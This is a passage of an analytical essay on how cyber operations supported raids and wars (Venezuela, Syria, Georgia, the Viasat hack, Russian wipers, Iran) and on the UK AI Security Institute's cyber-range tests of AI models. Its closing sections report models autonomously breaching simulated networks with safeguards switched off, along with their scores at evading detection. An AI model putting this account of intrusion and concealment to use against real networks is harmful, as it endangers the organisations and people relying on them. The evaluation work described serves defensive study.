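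The three-day figure is the least reliable, because SC Media was summarising the SecurityWeek article that gives 36 hours. Experts have drawn opposite conclusions from the two-hour figure. Gary Barlet, a former Air Force cyber officer, told Axios that power would not have come back so quickly if the Americans had bombed the substations. The experts who spoke to CyberScoop thought a couple of hours was consistent with a physical attack. Operators can sometimes route power around a damaged substation, so the length of the outage is weak evidence of its cause unless we know which sites came back and how.

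Other clues are just as ambiguous. Barlet noted that the lights went off at once, without the flicker of an ordinary rolling blackout, and another expert said that only areas where the operation took place lost power. Gunfire at a nearby substation could produce the same pattern. A woman who lives near Fuerte Tiuna told New Lines Magazine (*After Maduro's capture, Venezuelans now live in fear and uncertainty*) that her power went out after the first explosion. Her account fits a physical cause slightly better, though she is only one witness and a hacker could have timed the outage to match the bombing.

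The Americans may also have used graphite bombs, which short-circuit electrical equipment. J. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, suggested that spies or Venezuelan accomplices might simply have flipped switches by hand. He also noted that very old equipment can be harder to hack remotely. The grid was already so unreliable that a deliberate cyber effect is hard to tell from ordinary failure, as Louise Marie Hurel writes in RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*. In 2019, Maduro blamed an American cyber attack for a huge blackout that most experts attributed to decay and a fire.

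A combination of hacking and gunfire is the most plausible explanation. Earl Shockley, a veteran grid engineer, suggested that an attacker could first shut off power and radars to confuse defenders, then damage the equipment so that operators couldn't quickly restore power. This would explain why most residents lost power for minutes and people near the base for many hours. But almost all the evidence for the brief outage across the wider city comes from unnamed officials. Aguana said her team in Venezuela had not seen a widespread blackout, and Miller had found no real proof of one. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos doubts the public will ever get an answer, partly because the state power company may not have the data.

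### Air defences that barely worked

The blackout may not have mattered much to the outcome. Hurel argues that, even if hackers caused it, the mission depended on disabling the air defences, which the Americans could have done by jamming or bombing with or without a blackout. She adds that a large cyber attack would have risked revealing access to Venezuelan networks, and that this access could be more useful afterwards for watching the government that remained in power.

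Venezuela's Russian S-300 and Buk-M2 missile systems were not connected to radar when the Americans arrived, officials told the New York Times, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Air Defenses in Venezuela Failed During U.S. Operation* (2026). The systems may not have worked for years. The raid began in part with strikes on places where Venezuela kept its Buks, and some of the wreckage was in storage facilities, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian air defence systems in Venezuela were not connected to radars* (2026).

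The defenders were not on full alert either. On 28 December, Venezuela's defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, had proposed cancelling Christmas leave and raising military readiness nationwide. Maduro ignored the warning, according to an intelligence report described in *Un informe de inteligencia revela que Nicolás Maduro ignoró una alerta militar* (Barráez, 2026).

CSIS's *The Geopolitics of Maduro's Capture* notes that the mountains around Caracas could have hidden low-flying aircraft from radars outside the city, and that Venezuela may have struggled to connect its Chinese radars to its Russian missiles. The war in Ukraine had also taught the Americans what Russian air defence radars look like to a sensor. An analyst quoted in Army Technology's *Why did Venezuela's air defence fail in US Caracas raid* attributes the failure to jamming aircraft, which he says forced radar operators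 to turn up their power and expose themselves to missiles that home in on radar signals. This could only have happened if the S-300 radars were switched on and working, which is hard to reconcile with what officials told the New York Times.

The same problem affects the claim that hackers disrupted the air defence radars. If the big missile systems had no radar data, interfering with the radars can't have stopped them from firing. It could still have denied early warning to Venezuelan soldiers with machine guns or shoulder-fired missiles waiting for helicopters. Losing their handheld radios could have hampered those soldiers more. No official has given enough detail to show whether either effect made a difference.

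### Later disclosures

Officials who have spoken on the record since the raid have mostly described spying and jamming. On 8 September 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that cyber operations had built the "flawless intelligence picture" that enabled American forces to locate Maduro and seize him within four minutes of landing (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*). This was the most public acknowledgement so far of the role of hacking in the raid.

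Otto (2026), in *CIA's Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*, points out that Ellis did not describe any methods or explain how the CIA had confirmed Maduro's location. Ellis was also defending a reorganisation that had given the agency's hackers a higher status, so he had a reason to praise them. Still, his claim is easier to believe than the claims about the blackout, because finding one man is a normal task for spies and the soldiers evidently knew where to go.

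In October, a Space Force sergeant told the Wall Street Journal that he had jammed satellites to create a protective bubble around the forces capturing Maduro. *The Space Force Showed Us Its Weapons Used in Iran and Venezuela* (Holliday, 2026) describes the equipment as electromagnetic warfare systems. At least some of the "layered effects" that Caine mentioned alongside Cyber Command were therefore electronic warfare. The jamming might also explain some of the communications trouble that people have attributed to hackers.

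A federal court ruling confirmed that the United States also used Anthropic's AI model Claude in the operation, but its specific function remains secret, according to Martinez (2026), in *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro*. Claude could have done anything from summarising documents to helping hackers. Ellis said in September that AI gives cyber operations otherwise unimaginable speed and scale, but he was speaking generally. The raid is therefore not evidence that AI can disable air defences or a power grid.

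### Why the raids were favourable cases

The attackers had plenty of time to prepare. Israel bombed al-Kibar six months after it obtained the photographs, and American specialists had advised it on possible weaknesses in the target. Retired Rear Admiral Mark Montgomery thinks that planners of the Venezuela raid probably needed months to find the cyber targets, days to prepare the physical ones, and a single night to attack both. During Trump's first term, the CIA had already disabled the computer network of Maduro's intelligence service, and Cyber Command had interrupted the satellite communications of Russian mercenaries sent to protect him. *The Cyber Regime Change Pipe Dream* (Uren, 2025) recounts that both operations worked as intended. Maduro nevertheless stayed in power until soldiers captured him. Nobody has said when the preparation for Iran began, though the Americans had been placing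 implants in Iranian networks since Nitro Zeus.

A raid also gives the defender little time to recover. According to the Israeli military's statement in PBS's *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*, the Israeli F-15s returned four hours after takeoff. The Americans spent less than half an hour at the Iranian sites. An air defence crew that recovered as fast as Ukraine's power companies did in 2015 would still have been too late to respond to any of these raids.

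The attacker can usually choose the night as well. If an intruder loses access the day before a raid, the planners may be able to wait or send more jammers. They have less freedom under a deadline. Israel wanted to strike Syria's reactor before it started operating, and approved the attack after learning that an American journalist was asking about Syria's nuclear work. Even so, Israel had much more choice of timing than a government whose enemy is already loading troops onto ships.

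The defenders were weak or already damaged, and the attackers had forces ready to exploit any gap. Syria had a large air defence system, but it was centralised and poorly placed to protect a secret reactor. Iran had lost some of its defences to Israeli bombs. Venezuela had not connected its best missiles to a radar. Each attacker then used aircraft to do something that the defender couldn't undo by restoring its computer systems.

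We also can't learn much from these cases about how often such attacks work. Officials can boast about a cyber attack after a successful raid, but they have good reasons to keep quiet about one that failed or that commanders decided not to trust. We therefore don't know how many attempts there were for these three successes.

The American military now treats this kind of support as routine. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting chief of Cyber Command and the NSA, told senators that commanders were using cyber weapons just as they use physical ones, "not sprinkling cyber on". The Joint Staff has set up a group to build cyber and other non-kinetic effects into the planning of every operation.

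Erica Lonergan, a cyber policy scholar at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, welcomes the change. She told The Record that Iran and Venezuela suggest the "ideal use cases" for cyber operations in support of conventional forces, but she would not use them to predict how a conflict with an adversary like China would go. Her caution seems right. China has a much larger and better-maintained air defence than Venezuela, and its crews would probably be on alert in a crisis over Taiwan. American aircraft would also have to get through night after night, against operators who had seen the first attack and had time to change their networks.

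## Cyber attacks at the start of longer wars

A longer war, unlike a raid, gives the defender time to recover from a cyber attack by replacing equipment, rerouting messages and learning to work without the damaged system. Hackers supported the Russian invasions of Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2022, and the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026. These wars are the best public evidence on whether a cyber attack can paralyse a force for days.

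### Georgia, 2008

The war in Georgia was the first in which hacking played a highly visible part. Attackers disabled or degraded important infrastructure, hijacked government computer systems and spread propaganda, as Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) recount in *Invisible Digital Front*.

It isn't clear that the hacking harmed Georgia's military command. The war lasted only five days, and the hacking and the conventional attack began almost simultaneously, so Kostyuk and Zhukov could not separate their effects. If a headquarters lost contact with its troops, the cause could have been a bomb, a jammer or a hacker. The war was also too short to show how well Georgia would have recovered.

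### The attack on Viasat

The evidence from Ukraine is much better. The American company Viasat owned KA-SAT, a satellite that provided internet service across Europe. Ukraine's armed forces and police were among its customers. Russian military intelligence attacked the satellite's network on 24 February 2022, the morning of the invasion.

The intruders entered around midnight through the remote-login gateway of a control centre in Turin. Viasat blamed a badly configured gateway in *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). *Reviewing the 2022 KA-SAT Incident* (Slowik, 2024) suggests, based on later presentations by Viasat staff, that the intruders may have logged in with a stolen password. From the gateway, they reached the part of the network that technicians used to manage customers' modems.

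At 03:02 UTC, twelve minutes after Vladimir Putin announced the invasion, some modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. As staff worked to force the flooding modems offline, others started doing the same.

Starting at about 04:15, large numbers of modems across much of Europe dropped off the network over about 45 minutes. The intruders had sent many of them a legitimate management command that overwrote data in their memory. The hardware still worked, and a factory reset could restore the modems, but they could not connect until then.

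The attack disconnected most of the active modems in Ukraine. It affected several thousand customers there and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Operators in central Europe lost remote contact with more than 5,000 wind turbines, although the turbines kept generating power. Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours. *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman, 2022) reports that some modems were still offline after more than two weeks. By the end of March, the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems to distributors.

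Most of the victims were outside Ukraine, so the attackers had little control over the spillover. This fits both Maschmeyer's trilemma and his caveat that a state with a lot at stake may accept less control.

Slowik thinks at least two teams were involved, because the flood and the modem attack used such different methods. The teams don't seem to have coordinated. Viasat's engineers were already responding to the flood more than an hour before the mass disconnection, which a careful planner would have avoided. The worst of the disruption also came about 85 minutes after Putin's announcement, too late to silence Ukrainian units before the first missiles landed.

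### How much it hurt Ukrainian command

In early March 2022, Victor Zhora, a senior official in Ukraine's communications security agency, told reporters that the attack had caused "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". He would not elaborate, and many people took him to mean military communications.

Later that year, Zhora told the journalist Kim Zetter that this was a misunderstanding. In Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, he said the armed forces used satellite links only as a backup. They relied mainly on landlines, which kept working, so commanders could still coordinate with their forces and with the country's leaders.

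Some readers objected that Zhora was retreating from his earlier statement. Zetter checked her recording and found that he had not specifically mentioned the military. Other readers pointed out that landlines don't reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed a satellite link once Russia jammed their radios. Zhora stood by his account. Someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military added that it didn't have enough Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much, and that mobile phones had never stopped working.

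Ukrainian officers who fought near Kyiv described a much worse disruption than Zhora did. "Military communications were completely paralyzed," Colonel Leonid Khoda, who commanded a tank brigade, told the Washington Post. Commanders had to travel to their troops' positions to give orders. But the officers blamed jamming, and the Post's report didn't mention Viasat.

Bateman thinks the loss of Viasat may well have added to these problems, because soldiers under fire could not easily tell a jammed link from a hacked one. He notes that Ukraine had reasons to give its allies an upbeat picture and Viasat had reasons to play down its embarrassment.

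The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Zhora was mainly describing links between headquarters, which could use landlines, while the officers were describing links to units in the field. The hack most likely made a bad situation somewhat worse for some front-line units for a few days. Ukraine began receiving Starlink satellite terminals as a replacement four days after the hack.

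Experts nevertheless disagree about how much the hack mattered. Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity analyst, called it "perhaps the most strategically impactful cyber operation in wartime history". James Lewis, another analyst, concluded that it gave Russia no military advantage. Both could be nearly right, because armies have carried out so few disruptive cyber attacks in wartime that even the most effective one may have achieved little.

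### Other networks and the wipers

Hackers also attacked Triolan, a large Ukrainian internet provider, on the day of the invasion and again on 9 March. Each attack disrupted service for perhaps a day or two. In late March, Russia attacked Ukrtelecom, the country's largest landline provider. The company cut off most private and business customers to protect its service for the armed forces and critical infrastructure. Its connectivity fell by 85 percent, but that figure greatly overstates the attack's success. Ukrtelecom had largely restored service by the next day, and the government said military operations were unaffected.

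Russia launched an even larger campaign with wipers, malware that disables computers by erasing their data. Microsoft counted 22 organisations that faced destructive attacks in the first week of the war. It then detected about three attacks a week for five weeks, and about one a week from mid-April to late June. The security company Mandiant counted attacks differently but also found a decline, from five in the first week to fewer than one a week through October.

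This was an extraordinary effort by peacetime standards. Russia used eight to ten families of destructive malware within a few months, a substantial share of all those ever discovered. Yet the damage seems to have been modest. Microsoft said the attacks had permanently destroyed files on hundreds of systems in dozens of organisations, but had a limited effect on the organisations' work. The head of Ukraine's cyber agency claimed Russia had not destroyed any databases, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's findings.

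The wipers mostly struck government offices and companies, not the army's weapons. Bateman found no publicly known case of Russian hackers directly disrupting Ukrainian military equipment in the field. The Economist reported that hackers had penetrated and disrupted some unspecified military networks or equipment, with "surprisingly limited" visible effects. Much of Ukraine's equipment dated from the Soviet era and probably had few network connections to attack.

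Ukraine might have hidden some failures, but researchers and journalists extensively documented the effects of Russian jamming, which Ukraine also had reason to hide. If hacking had silenced many batteries or brigades, some of their soldiers would probably have talked about it.

### Why Russia's attacks achieved so little

The obvious explanation is that Russia hadn't prepared enough. It clearly prepared for the first day, since the Viasat attack and the wipers required advance planning, but it seems to have had little in reserve. Microsoft saw four new types of wiper in the first week and none between early April and late June. According to Mandiant, Russian hackers turned to quicker, cruder methods and made more mistakes. They also kept up their operations against other countries, which left fewer people for Ukraine.

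Ukraine's defence was also unusually good. The country had spent years improving its security after earlier Russian attacks, and its internet was spread among many companies whose engineers repaired damage quickly. In April 2022, Russian military intelligence tried to cut power in one region with an improved version of the malware it had used in Kyiv in 2016. Ukrainian responders and the Slovak security company ESET caught the attack in progress and stopped it. Zhora said it would have affected 1.5 to 2 million people if it had succeeded.

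ESET's role shows the importance of foreign help. Bateman describes the support from governments and technology companies as unprecedented. It is hard to say how Ukraine would have done without this support, because it arrived alongside Ukraine's own preparations. An island under blockade might find it harder to get replacement equipment.

Russia also had missiles, which could hit many of the same targets. In November 2022, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that 4.5 million Ukrainians had lost power after physical strikes on the grid. Hacking suits an attacker who wants to limit the damage or reverse it later, but Russia soon stopped trying to do either. Bateman estimates that conventional weapons did at least a hundred times more damage than hacking in almost every category of target.

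Some analysts think Russia wanted Ukraine's networks to stay up. The Record's *An interview with the chief technical officer at Ukrtelecom* mentions the theory that Russian forces needed the internet for their own communications or for spying. Experts whom Kostyuk and Zhukov interviewed in 2015 had suggested something similar, since Ukraine's telecom networks generally used Russian hardware and software that Moscow could monitor. The theory could explain some restraint against internet providers, but not the wipers or the attack on Viasat.

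A good defence explains why each attack did little damage, but it is a less convincing explanation for the sudden fall in the number of attacks, which began within weeks. A shortage of prepared attacks would explain the fall better, as would a switch to missiles. In a future war, a state with many more hackers, human or AI, could avoid the shortage, but it would still need a good reason to hack a power station that it could hit with a missile.

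Bateman suspects that Russia's hacking might not have been much more useful even without several of its problems. SWP, a German foreign policy institute, similarly points to problems that more hackers would not necessarily solve, such as uncertain effects and the different speeds at which hackers and conventional forces operate. But all of this comes from one war, and researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) caution that attackers learn from their mistakes and that cyber operations could turn out differently in another conflict.

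### A statistical test

Russia and Ukraine had been fighting in cyberspace since 2014, which gave Kostyuk and Zhukov enough data to look for a pattern. They collected reports of 1,841 cyber attacks by both sides between August 2013 and February 2016, and of 26,289 violent events in Donbas, the region of eastern Ukraine where government forces were fighting Russian-backed rebels. They counted an event only if more than one source reported it.

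Their main analysis covers the most intense fighting, from May 2014 to February 2015. For each day, they counted four things: violence by government forces, violence by rebels, and cyber attacks by each side. They then used a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each count from all four counts on previous days:

Yₜ = B₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + BₚYₜ₋ₚ + GXₜ + μ₀ + μ₁t + eₜ

Yₜ is the set of four counts on day t. The B terms measure how strongly counts from the previous p days predict those on day t. X covers elections, holidays and ceasefires, the two μ terms allow for a steady trend, and e is the variation left over.

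A burst of cyber attacks should precede a drop in the other side's violence if hacking weakened its forces, or a rise in the hackers' own side's violence if they were supporting its offensives. Kostyuk and Zhukov found neither pattern. The table shows their tests of whether one count helps to predict another. A small p-value means that the relationship is unlikely to be chance.

| Earlier events | Later events | F-statistic | p-value |
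|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel violence | Government violence | 40.26 | 0.00 |
| Government violence | Rebel violence | 12.29 | 0.00 |
| Pro-rebel cyber attacks | Government violence | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| Pro-Ukrainian cyber attacks | Rebel violence | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| Pro-rebel cyber attacks | Rebel violence | 2.70 | 0.10 |
| Pro-Ukrainian cyber attacks | Government violence | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Each side's violence strongly predicted the other's. When rebels attacked more, for example, government violence rose and peaked about two days later. Cyber attacks predicted almost nothing, and the hackers didn't even seem to respond to each other. Kostyuk and Zhukov found a similar result for Syria's civil war, using data on 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 violent events.

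This is good evidence that most of the hacking in these wars had no visible effect on the fighting, but the hacking was mostly crude. Common types included flooding a website with traffic and breaking into security cameras. One volunteer group, the Ukrainian Cyber Forces, carried out about three-quarters of the attacks in the Ukrainian data. Its founder said he had offered, without success, to cooperate with Ukraine's security service. A state attacking command posts after years of preparation would be doing something very different.

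Kostyuk and Zhukov counted cyber attacks by day for the whole country, because they could not reliably locate the targets. Their data would probably also miss a brief success, such as hackers blinding one radar for twenty minutes while aircraft passed. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a lasting, widespread effect than against brief support for a single operation.

Kostyuk and Zhukov compare the coordination they saw with how aircraft and ground troops worked together in the First World War, when armies used planes mainly for reconnaissance and had not yet learned to use them effectively in support of an attack. By 2026, the United States and Israel had practised coordinating hackers with attacking forces in several raids.

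### Iran, 2026

The two countries began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, in what the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. The opening strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and many other senior officials and commanders. Two days later, General Dan Caine told reporters that Cyber Command and Space Command had been among the "first movers". He said their operations had disrupted communications and sensor networks, leaving Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively", according to Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*.

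Taken literally, Caine's words meant that the United States had paralysed Iran's forces, but he didn't say which networks had failed or for how long. He also credited space and cyber operations together, and the Space Force has since shown reporters satellite-jamming equipment it used in Iran. Some of the disruption may therefore have come from electronic warfare. The bombing would have cut communications too.

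Before the attack on Khamenei, Israel had spent years gaining access to mobile phone networks and nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras. One camera showed where senior officials' bodyguards and drivers parked. The Financial Times reported that this access helped confirm that Khamenei was meeting officials at his compound on the morning of the attack. According to *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026), a cyber operation then disrupted nearby mobile phones so that his guards could not receive a warning.

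If the report is right, the phone disruption was especially useful support for the strike because it had to work only in one neighbourhood and for a short time, and the bombs made the result permanent. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* notes that the CIA had also passed Israel information from human sources about Khamenei's location, so hacking was not Israel's only source. Even without the phone disruption, a warning might have come too late to save him.

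### Did hackers attack the air defences?

Caine's reference to sensor networks could include air defence radars. But before he spoke, a former American operator told Breaking Defense that cyber attacks had probably not disrupted Iran's early warning or air defence systems. The operator thought the United States had probably used up much of its access in 2019.

In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory air strike, and Cyber Command instead attacked computers that controlled Iranian missile launchers. No aircraft followed to take advantage of the disruption. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the United States used a resource with little Stealth in a crisis with moderate stakes, and it may have wished it still had that resource in 2026.

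Neither the operator nor the other six people interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Here's how cyber could have been used to target Iran* had inside knowledge of Epic Fury. The argument about access is also incomplete. American officials say hackers helped suppress Iranian air defences during Midnight Hammer in 2025, six years after the access was supposedly used up. If so, the United States had either kept some access or gained more. The operator's stronger reason is that Iran's air defences were already in poor condition after the 2025 bombing, so hackers had less to add.

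### The four-hour advantage

About four hours into the bombing, Iran's internet went down across the country. Traffic fell to about 1 percent of normal, according to CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*. Uren attributes the shutdown to the Iranian government, which often cuts internet access during unrest. CSIS is less sure and says the United States or Israel could have caused it. Williams (2026), in *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*, points out that blackouts like this make it harder to tell a government's own controls from an enemy's attack.

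Uren argues that American and Israeli dominance in cyberspace was enormously useful, but only for a few hours. Once bombs start falling, people abandon their usual routines and go to bunkers, so years of data on where they park and whom they meet lose much of their value. A victim that realises how deeply its networks are compromised may also take drastic steps, such as shutting down the internet. If Uren is right, a more effective attack gives the victim more reason to cut off the attacker's access.

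His first point is persuasive, and Israeli sources told the Financial Times much the same thing. But it applies to spying, not to code that has already disabled a radar. His second point depends on how the attacker gets in. Shutting down the public internet would block an intruder who controls a hacked phone network from abroad, but it would do much less against code already inside an isolated military network. Uren also doubts that Iran cut the connection solely because of cyber attacks.

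Four hours therefore does not measure how long the military advantage lasted. Caine said that cyber and space forces kept adding effects throughout the first 57 hours. A former cyber operator told Breaking Defense that hackers would probably keep helping to assess bomb damage and find surviving leaders. This work could be very useful even if it didn't stop Iranian units from fighting.

Williams gives hacking a larger role than Uren does, arguing that it increasingly shapes the early phases of war and no longer only supports other operations. But her evidence from Iran also comes from the opening strikes and from Caine's statements. She adds that the US military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude to help choose missile targets, but this is not evidence that AI ran the cyber attack.

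### Iran kept fighting

Iran responded within two days by striking American bases in Bahrain, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. A drone also attacked a British air base in Cyprus. Britain then let the United States use its bases to intercept Iranian missiles. Some Iranian units could evidently still receive orders or were following orders given in advance.

Because Caine used the word "effectively", his claim could hold even though Iran fired missiles. Iran might have fired more, or coordinated them better, if its networks had been working. But its forces were also losing commanders, launchers and headquarters to bombs, so even a sharp drop in missile fire would not show how much the cyber attacks had contributed. CSIS notes that Iran's command system is decentralised, which may reduce the effect of losing the country's cyber leadership. If missile crews have similar freedom to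 act, it would be difficult to paralyse them by attacking a headquarters.

The war did not end quickly. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026 to end it, but the agreement expired on 17 August without a permanent deal (Scripps News, *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight*, 2026). Ten days later, Iran was still disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz and the war was draining American military stocks (Ben Ari, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*, 2026). In October, the United States reduced its presence at posts in the region because of threats and attacks by Iran and its Houthi allies in Yemen, sources told CBS News (*Iran War Updates*).

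ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the two sides were still exchanging strikes by late November, though less intensely than in the early weeks. On 4 December, Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable, and more tankers came under attack. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that the American military had just destroyed its second Iranian mine-laying drone in a week.

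This doesn't contradict Caine, who was describing the first days, because a force can be confused at first and fighting again two days later. But the war gives reason to doubt that a cyber strike can be expected to decide a war. The attackers had years of access, complete surprise and control of the air, and they killed Iran's supreme leader at the outset. Nine months later, Iran could still threaten one of the world's most important shipping routes.

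### Losing communications without losing the ability to fight

This may be partly because armies can do a lot without their best communications. In 2026, Russian troops in Ukraine lost access to Starlink when the service stopped working for unverified terminals. Many units had been using terminals bought in third countries. Although this wasn't a hack, it was close to what a cyber attacker would hope to achieve, because it affected many units and lasted much longer than a few hours.

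Russian artillery fire partly recovered. Ukrainian soldiers told the Kyiv Post that it was less responsive than before and often hit previously mapped positions instead of adjusting to live information. Russian units relied more on ordinary radio, which is easier to intercept. The loss was serious for Russia and helped Ukraine, but it did not stop Russian artillery fire.

Khoda's tank brigade came closest to paralysis of these cases. By his account, its communications failed completely, but jamming caused the failure and his side still held Kyiv. In Iran, the effects of hacking are hard to separate from those of an enormous bombing campaign. No public evidence from Georgia, Ukraine or Iran shows a cyber attack stopping many units from acting coherently for days.

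These wars don't rule out such an attack. Russia ran short of prepared attacks, and Iran's military networks may have been harder to reach than its phones and traffic cameras. An attacker might also learn to spread out its attacks. Bateman suggests that armed forces with limited cyber capacity could attack in short, intense waves, each closely coordinated with conventional operations, and rebuild their access in between. This would confuse the defender several times instead of once, but the defender would have time between waves to find out how the last one worked.

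## What AI adds to the attacker

Russia seems to have used up most of its prepared attacks within weeks of invading Ukraine, and it had too few people free to build new ones quickly. A state whose AI systems could do those people's work would be much less likely to run short of attacks. The best public evidence on how close AI is to doing this comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and has a model try to plan and carry out a whole attack on one by itself.

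### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including mapping the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

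In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI then tested a later version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the office-network part of the range, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

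Both ranges are easier than a real target. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks once it had access to them.

### Zero Energy

AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. AISI spent five months on it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. In the earlier ranges, the builders had deliberately left a weak route for the model to find, but they left none in Zero Energy.

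AISI told the model to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section and gave it no further guidance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the range in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 1 December 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, although it might have with more time or different instructions.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
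|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

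GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI has not published a time for human attackers on this range. Some press coverage contrasted the five-hour run with the five months AISI spent building the network, but building a network is a different job from breaking into it.

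How the models got in probably matters more than how fast they did it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had never seen this in its ranges before. An attacker on a military network needs the same ability, because the network will contain software that no public guide explains.

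### What Zero Energy left out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. The results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. This limitation matters much less for a first strike, since a state preparing one would presumably use a model without such safeguards.

A bigger limitation is that the range had automated protection on its machines but no security team responding to attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage. An attacker who wants to stay hidden until the first hour of a war must be able to do all three.

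If a security team had a 5 percent chance of catching the intruder in each hour, an attack as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run would escape notice about 11 percent of the time. An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would escape notice 45 percent of the time, and one as long as its fastest run would do so 76 percent of the time. Speed could therefore partly make up for poor concealment, unless working faster also makes the intruder easier to notice.

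Some evidence suggests that concealment is the weak point. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GPT-6 Astra sets of separate challenges for different hacking skills. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 percent in simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 percent in evasion, compared with 51 percent for the older model. That evasion score may be good enough for attackers who want to finish within hours, but it would be a serious problem for an operation that has to stay hidden for years, like Volt Typhoon's.

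A misconfigured router in Zero Energy also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. They still had no passwords, but they effectively began with a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test models with and without this foothold separately in the next version. Until then, Zero Energy is better evidence about what a model can do inside a network than about how it gets in.

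AISI had also turned off one of Windows' stronger protections, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and had not installed the latest patches. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The missing protections and the setup error may explain much of the difference between this finding and AISI's.

The range was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Most companies' networks are very different, but a closed military network may be more similar. The bigger difference for an attacker is that an air defence network contains radars and specialised computers as well as ordinary Windows machines.

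AISI calls its results a lower bound. A larger budget, better supporting software or a human expert steering the model could each improve them, and a military cyber unit would have all three. AISI also didn't measure how much the models help a skilled human attacker.

### How fast the models are improving

AISI also tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 80 percent. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of 16 minutes, which means the model would succeed 80 percent of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

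If time horizons double every d months, a horizon that starts at H₀ grows after t months to:

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time d at eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether these two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

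By then the test was too easy to give a reliable figure for the best models, and AISI had timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. But the upward trend is clear. METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons for software work, has found a similar doubling time of about four months.

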